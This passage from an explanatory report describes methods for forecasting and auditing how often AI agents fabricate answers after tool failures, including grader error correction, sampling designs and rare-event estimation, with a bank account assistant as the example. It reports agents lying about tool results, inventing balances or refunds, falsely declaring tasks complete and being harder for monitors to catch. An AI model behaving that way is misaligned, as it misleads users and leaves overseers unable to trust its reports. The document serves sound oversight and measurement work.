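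OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports that Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than Sol's. If the monitor misses more of Astra's misbehaviour, the real reduction is smaller than the measured one. Grading live traffic with the same monitor would not reveal the error, because the monitor would miss the same kinds of misbehaviour there.

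### Other companies' traffic and public conversations

The ChatGPT forecasts leave out API and enterprise traffic, temporary chats, and users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data. A bank that uses GPT-5.4 through the API would therefore have to replay its own conversations to forecast its error rates.

Outside researchers usually have no logs to replay. Williams and colleagues tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publish their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three newer models each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, and the team compared the results with real ChatGPT rates.

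The average error of forecasts from WildChat was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to get a rough idea of which problems are common, but would often rank two models wrongly.

These averages are too optimistic for fabrication after a tool failure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and looked separately at six behaviours linked to agents, including lying about tools and fabricated facts. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. A few cases may account for much of that figure, because ratios become very large when one of the two rates is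 close to zero. Larger errors are still plausible, because few of the WildChat conversations they sampled would lead a model into a long series of tool calls. About two-thirds of the conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance, but Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Hiding the reasoning should have less effect on estimates of fabrication after a tool failure, because a grader that sees the payload can recognise an invented balance without reading the model's reasoning.

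Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. An OpenAI model judged the replies by its own standard of misalignment. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which uses invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll caution that the judge may favour OpenAI's models, and that both rankings may largely reflect ordinary faults such as hallucination. They had no production rates from the other three companies, so the agreement does not show that either test predicts how often those companies' users receive a fabricated answer.

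## Checking the estimate against audited live traffic

The exposure formula and the replay both produce forecasts. To check a forecast, the operator has to compare what the agent told real users with what its tools had returned. Reading 100,000 answers by hand is impractical, so a grader has to label most of them, and graders make mistakes. When fabrications are rare, the grader's false alarms can outnumber the real fabrications.

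### The procedure

1. Define the event in writing before looking at any answers, and decide the borderline cases.
2. Draw answers at random from all the traffic in a fixed period, including answers for which the agent called no tool.
3. Keep the payloads beside each answer, with the user's question and the tool's description.
4. Have the grader label every answer in the sample.
5. Have people label a subset without seeing the grader's labels.
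6. Use the human labels to correct the grader's rate.
7. Compare the corrected rate and its interval with the forecast.

The audit needs to use the same definition of fabrication as the forecast. In the bank example, counting flat denials after empty results as fabrications raised the exposure from 3.9% to 6.3% of tasks, so an audit that counted them would appear to refute a forecast that excluded them.

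The harness should save each payload when the call happens, because the balance may have changed by the time a reviewer looks it up. It should also save the service's original response, in case a wrapper lost data on the way to the agent.

A forecast can match an audit even if both rates are wrong. Williams and colleagues graded simulated and real GPT-5.4 replies with the same instructions, and found 198.2 cases of lying about tools per 100,000 simulated turns and 206.8 per 100,000 real ones. They validated their graders but warn that the graders may be imperfect, and they don't publish the graders' error rates. If the graders wrongly flagged 100 of every 100,000 honest turns, about half of the cases in both figures would be false alarms, and the forecast would look just as accurate.

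### Why grader error dominates at low rates

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real fabrications that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of all other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true fabrication rate, the share of answers that the grader flags is:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term counts real fabrications and the second counts false alarms. Solving for p gives the correction:

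p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Suppose the grader flags 1,000 of 100,000 answers, an observed rate of 1%, and its sensitivity is 90%.

| Specificity | False alarms | True fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 99.5% | 497 | 0.56% |
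| 99.9% | 99 | 1.00% |

If a grader classifies 99% of honest answers correctly, an agent that never fabricates could therefore have a measured fabrication rate of 1%. Sensitivity affects the estimate much less. At a specificity of 99.5%, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 0.56% to 0.63%.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. At the rate Williams and colleagues measured, their roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would contain about 1,450 flagged cases of lying about tools, so the sampling error is only about 5% of the rate. But if the grader wrongly flagged 0.05% of honest turns, 350 of those cases would be false alarms.

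Specificity is also hard to measure precisely enough. If the grader flags five of 1,000 answers that people have confirmed are honest, the estimated specificity is 99.5%, but the 95% interval runs from 98.8% to 99.8%. With an observed rate of 1%, the true rate could then be anything from 0% to 0.93%.

Checking the flagged answers gives a better estimate for less work. Suppose reviewers examine 200 of the 1,000 flagged answers and confirm 100 as fabrications. The flagged answers then contain between about 430 and 570 fabrications. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives a true rate of 0.48% to 0.63% without requiring an estimate of the specificity.

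This calculation still assumes the grader's sensitivity is known. The operator can estimate it by running the grader on fabrications from its own fault-injection tests, though these may be easier to recognise than those in live traffic. The same tests can't be used to estimate specificity, because every payload in them is defective and they therefore contain none of the correct answers that make up most live traffic.

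### What graders get wrong

Researchers often report the agreement between two graders as *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort 216 runs into behaviour categories such as retry loops, drift from the goal and fabrication. The models chose the same category for 67% of runs, a kappa of 0.58. They agreed with each other on 94% of runs, a kappa of 0.91, when they compared final answers with the known correct ones.

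An auditor should therefore ask the grader a narrow question, such as whether the stated balance appears in the payload. But the 0.91 does not measure accuracy in live traffic, which has no list of correct answers, and two models can agree because they make the same mistake. Agreement of 94% is also too low to estimate a rare error reliably. If a tenth of the remaining 6% were false alarms, they would make up 0.6% of answers, about three times GPT-5.4's measured rate of lying about tools.

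A model does much worse if it has to judge whether an answer is correct without a way to check it. An early version of the monitor by Kaynar and colleagues worked this way. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

Agreement with human labels is better evidence, but the published samples are small. Sethi and colleagues had one person label 30 answers, using the same evidence as the grader. The grader's labels matched that person's on 94.4% of the answers to questions within the tool's purpose. The grader also identified all ten fabrications in the sample, but that result is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 69%.

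The same check exposed a serious weakness in how the grader handles questions outside the tool's purpose, where a refusal can be truthful. The grader had labelled ten answers to such questions as unfaithful refusals, and the annotator confirmed none of them. A bank whose customers often ask its account assistant for credit scores could get many such false alarms.

A grader can also miss a whole category. Sethi and colleagues tried a second model as a grader and abandoned it because it never used the unfaithful-refusal label. Such a grader has 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity for unfaithful refusals, which makes the correction's denominator zero, so no formula can recover the true rate.

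*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a study of agents that falsely claim to have finished a task, provides the most pessimistic evidence. In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that isn't in the airline's database. Advani collected 9,876 runs of simulated customer service and labelled 616 as false successes. Five models then judged a sample of the runs under several prompts.

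The study scores each judge by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5. No judge scored above 0.64, even with the task's full requirements in its prompt. Advani attributes this to judges treating confident closing messages as evidence of success. However, when the judges saw only the user's requests and the tool outputs, the best score was only 0.605, so hiding the agent's words does not fix the problem.

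A simple classifier trained on words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. On a second benchmark, where the input was sequences of API calls instead of conversations, it scored 0.95. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only about 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class raised that to between 0.79 and 0.83, so the bank would need to label some of its own conversations.

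Advani also reports that the classifier found 72% of false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, while the best judge found 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs but about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could have found at most about 22% of the false successes.

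The classifier's flags would be correct much less often at the error rates an operator is likely to face. Half of them were correct when 7% of the runs were false successes. If only 0.4% of answers are fabrications and a detector flags 10% of all answers, at least 96% of its flags will be wrong, even if it catches every fabrication.

Comparing a stated balance with a payload should be easier than judging a whole task. An agent that truthfully reports changing a reservation but changes it incorrectly may also count as a false success in Advani's data, and a judge is unlikely to spot that error from the conversation. The low scores therefore don't show that the bank's grader will fail on the bank's own traffic, but they are a reason to test it there.

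### The OK or FAILED line as a detector

An operator could also use the agent's own declaration. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, between 99.7% and 99.9% of responses marked FAILED were honest reports.

That figure comes from tests where every retrieval had failed, and it is neither a sensitivity nor a specificity. In live traffic, the agent may also reject good data. As an invented example, suppose that 200 of 10,000 calls fail silently and the agent marks all of them FAILED, but also marks 1% of the 9,800 good results FAILED. About a third of its FAILED declarations would be false alarms, and it would wrongly tell 98 customers that their data was unavailable.

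The line also can't reveal a failure that the agent hasn't noticed. If the agent accepts half a table as complete, it will presumably write OK. Fabrications are therefore most likely to be in responses that are marked OK or lack the line, and auditors should spend most of their time on those. They should also check a few FAILED responses, because Sethi and colleagues found some that correctly declared a failure but then gave a false reason for it.

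The line is more useful as an easy way to count noticed failures. A sudden rise in FAILED declarations after calls that returned a success status would be a good reason to inspect the payloads.

### Combining machine and human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method for combining many machine labels with a few human ones. It starts with the grader's rate on the whole sample and corrects it by the average difference between the human and machine labels on the subset that people checked:

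estimate = grader's rate on all answers + (human rate − grader's rate) on the checked answers

The auditor doesn't need to know the grader's sensitivity or specificity, as long as people check a random subset. A poor grader then widens the interval without biasing the estimate.

Suppose the grader flags 1% of 100,000 answers, and people label 2,000 of those answers chosen at random (all figures are invented). The grader flagged 20 of the 2,000. People confirm ten of those and find one fabrication the grader missed, so the rate from human labels is 11 in 2,000, or 0.55%. The estimate is 1.00% + (0.55% − 1.00%) = 0.55%.

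In this example, adding the machine labels does not narrow the interval. The human labels alone would give 0.55%, with an interval of about ±0.32 percentage points. The grader's labels differed from the human labels 11 times, which equals the number of fabrications. The basic method narrows the interval only if disagreements are rarer than fabrications, and few graders meet that standard when fabrications are rare. With two disagreements instead of 11, the interval would shrink to about ±0.15 points.

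A weighted version of the method gives an unreliable grader less influence by multiplying both of the grader's rates by a factor estimated from the data. Here, half of the grader's flags are correct, so the factor is about one half, and the interval shrinks to about ±0.24 points.

Human labels also contain errors, and neither version corrects them. In an earlier round of labelling, Sethi and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.877 between human annotators. Two people should therefore label some of the same answers, so the auditor can see how much the rate from human labels depends on who labelled them.

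### Oversampling suspicious payloads

A random subset contains few fabrications, so reviewers spend most of their time on good answers. They can find more fabrications by oversampling answers that followed suspicious payloads, such as empty lists, redaction marks or values that don't match the schema. They must then reweight the results because the sample no longer represents the traffic.

In an invented example, 2,000 of 100,000 answers followed a suspicious payload. Reviewers check 500 of these and 500 of the other 98,000.

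| Payload | Answers | Checked | Fabrications found | Each checked answer represents | Estimated fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2,000 | 500 | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 500 | 1 | 196 | 196 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 51 | | 396 |

The reviewers found fabrications in 5.1% of the answers they checked, but the reweighted estimate for live traffic is 0.40%. At that rate, a simple random sample of 1,000 answers would have contained only about four with fabrications.

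Half of the estimate comes from the single fabrication found after an ordinary payload, and the 95% interval for that row runs from about 5 to 1,090 fabrications. An auditor who wants the most precise total would therefore assign most of the checks to ordinary payloads, about 880 of the 1,000 in this example. The other 120 would go to suspicious payloads, which is still six times as many as in a random sample. An auditor who mainly wants to learn how the agent fabricates after failures would keep the even split.

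Reweighting works only if every answer has some chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance. If reviewers check only answers based on suspicious payloads, reweighting cannot account for fabrications in answers based on good data.

### Fabrications too rare to sample

Some fabrications are so harmful that the bank would want to know about them even if they occurred once in a million answers. An invented confirmation that a mortgage payment has gone through might be one. An ordinary audit would probably never find an error that rare, but two methods developed for other kinds of misbehaviour might help.

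Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a small test. For each test query, they estimate p, the probability that the model's reply shows the behaviour, even if it is only one in 10,000. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, among the highest scores, the score exceeded by one query in n often rises in a straight line with log n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

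Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 test queries predicted the highest probability of the behaviour among 10,000 to 90,000 queries to within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Forecasts of the chance that the behaviour would occur at least once, based on 1,000 test queries, were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. These forecasts are accurate enough to warn of a danger but far too rough to estimate exposure.

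The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones and that the test is large enough to reach the part of the tail where the line holds. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, as it would for the bank if a new type of tool failure appeared.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) looks for rare replies to a given query instead of rare queries. The method alters the model's internal activations to make bad replies more common, then generates replies with the altered model. To correct for the alteration, it weights each bad reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. In an invented example, if 300 of the altered model's 1,000 replies are fabrications and their average weight is 0.001, the real model's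 estimated fabrication rate for that query is 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.03%.

This technique, *importance sampling*, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. With 500 samples it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so a bank that rents its model through an API could not use it. The altered model must also be able to produce every reply that the real one can. Angell and colleagues tested the technique on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. The tests covered hallucination but not tool failures or long tasks.

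A rate for one query is also a poor guide to the rate for all traffic. When Angell and colleagues rephrased harmful requests without changing their meaning, the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. The bank would have to repeat the estimate for many real questions and average the results.

Grader error affects both methods, because both estimate how often a grader would flag the real model's replies. If the grader wrongly flags one honest reply in 1,000, both methods will give a rate of about 0.1% even if the model never fabricates.

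### A backward check

An operator can also work backward from an audited rate of lies to estimate how often tools fail. In the figures from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in 0.207% of turns. Sethi and colleagues measured a dishonest response rate of 14.1%. If tool failures led to lies at that rate, failures would occur in 0.207% / 14.1% ≈ 1.5% of turns.

The 14.1% rate covers both signalled and silent failures. For silent failures alone, the rate was 18.8%, which implies that silent failures occur in about 1.1% of turns.

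This result is plausible, but it isn't a measurement. The two rates describe different models, prompts and tools. The first rate is a share of turns, and some turns involve no tool call while others involve many. It also includes cases where the tool worked but the model misreported the result, and cases where the model invented a result without calling a tool. If those cases made up half the total, the implied frequency of silent failures would fall to about 0.55%.

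The implied frequency depends even more on the mix of failures. It would be 2.6% if every silent failure were an empty result, which has a dishonesty rate of 8.1%, and 0.46% if every one were a redacted value, which has a rate of 45.3%.

GPT-5.2 gives a further reason for caution. It lied about tools in only 0.065% of turns, so the same division implies silent failures in 0.35% of turns, less than a third of the figure for GPT-5.4. ChatGPT's tools may have changed between the two periods, but the estimates more likely differ because the models behaved differently, not because the tools failed at different rates.

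The check can still reveal a large error. Sethi and colleagues measured a dishonesty rate of 0.87% with the OK or FAILED line. An operator who mistakenly used that rate for an agent without the line would conclude that tools fail in 24% of turns, which should make them suspect the inputs.

### Tracing a mismatch

The bank can run a much stronger check by comparing the implied failure frequency with its own probes and audits. If it forecast 40 fabrications per 10,000 calls, as in the worked example, and the audit finds 82, it should first check that the forecast and the audit used the same definition, covered similar traffic and counted calls in the same way. It should also have people confirm the flagged answers, since a grader with a specificity of 99.6% would produce about 40 false alarms per 10,000 calls.

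If the difference remains, the bank can use the saved payloads to split the total by what happened before each fabrication. The counts below are invented, but the fabrication rates after each type of failure come from the benchmark.

| Per 10,000 calls | Forecast | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Failed calls | 500 | 510 |
| Failed calls with a redacted value | 5 | 97 |
| Fabrications after a redacted value | 2 | 44 |
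| Fabrications after other failures | 19 | 19 |
| Good results misreported | 19 | 19 |
| All fabrications | 40 | 82 |

The estimates of the overall failure frequency and the clean-call fabrication rate were almost right. The agent also fabricated after about 45% of redacted values, matching the benchmark rate. The forecast was wrong because redacted values were far more common than expected, so the bank should look for a change in the account service's permissions. Replacing the model or rerunning the benchmark would not address the cause.

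Different audit results would have revealed a different error in the estimate. If the audit had found five redacted values and 44 fabrications after other failures, the conditional rates would have been too low, and the bank would need to inject more faults into its own agent. If the extra fabrications had followed good data, the bank would need to check more clean calls. If no call had preceded them, the error would be in the term that the example set to zero.

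Splitting the total also leaves fewer cases in each row. If the bank expected five redacted values in an audit of 10,000 calls, chance could easily explain finding eight, but not 97. Before changing an input because of a small difference, the bank should audit more calls of that type.
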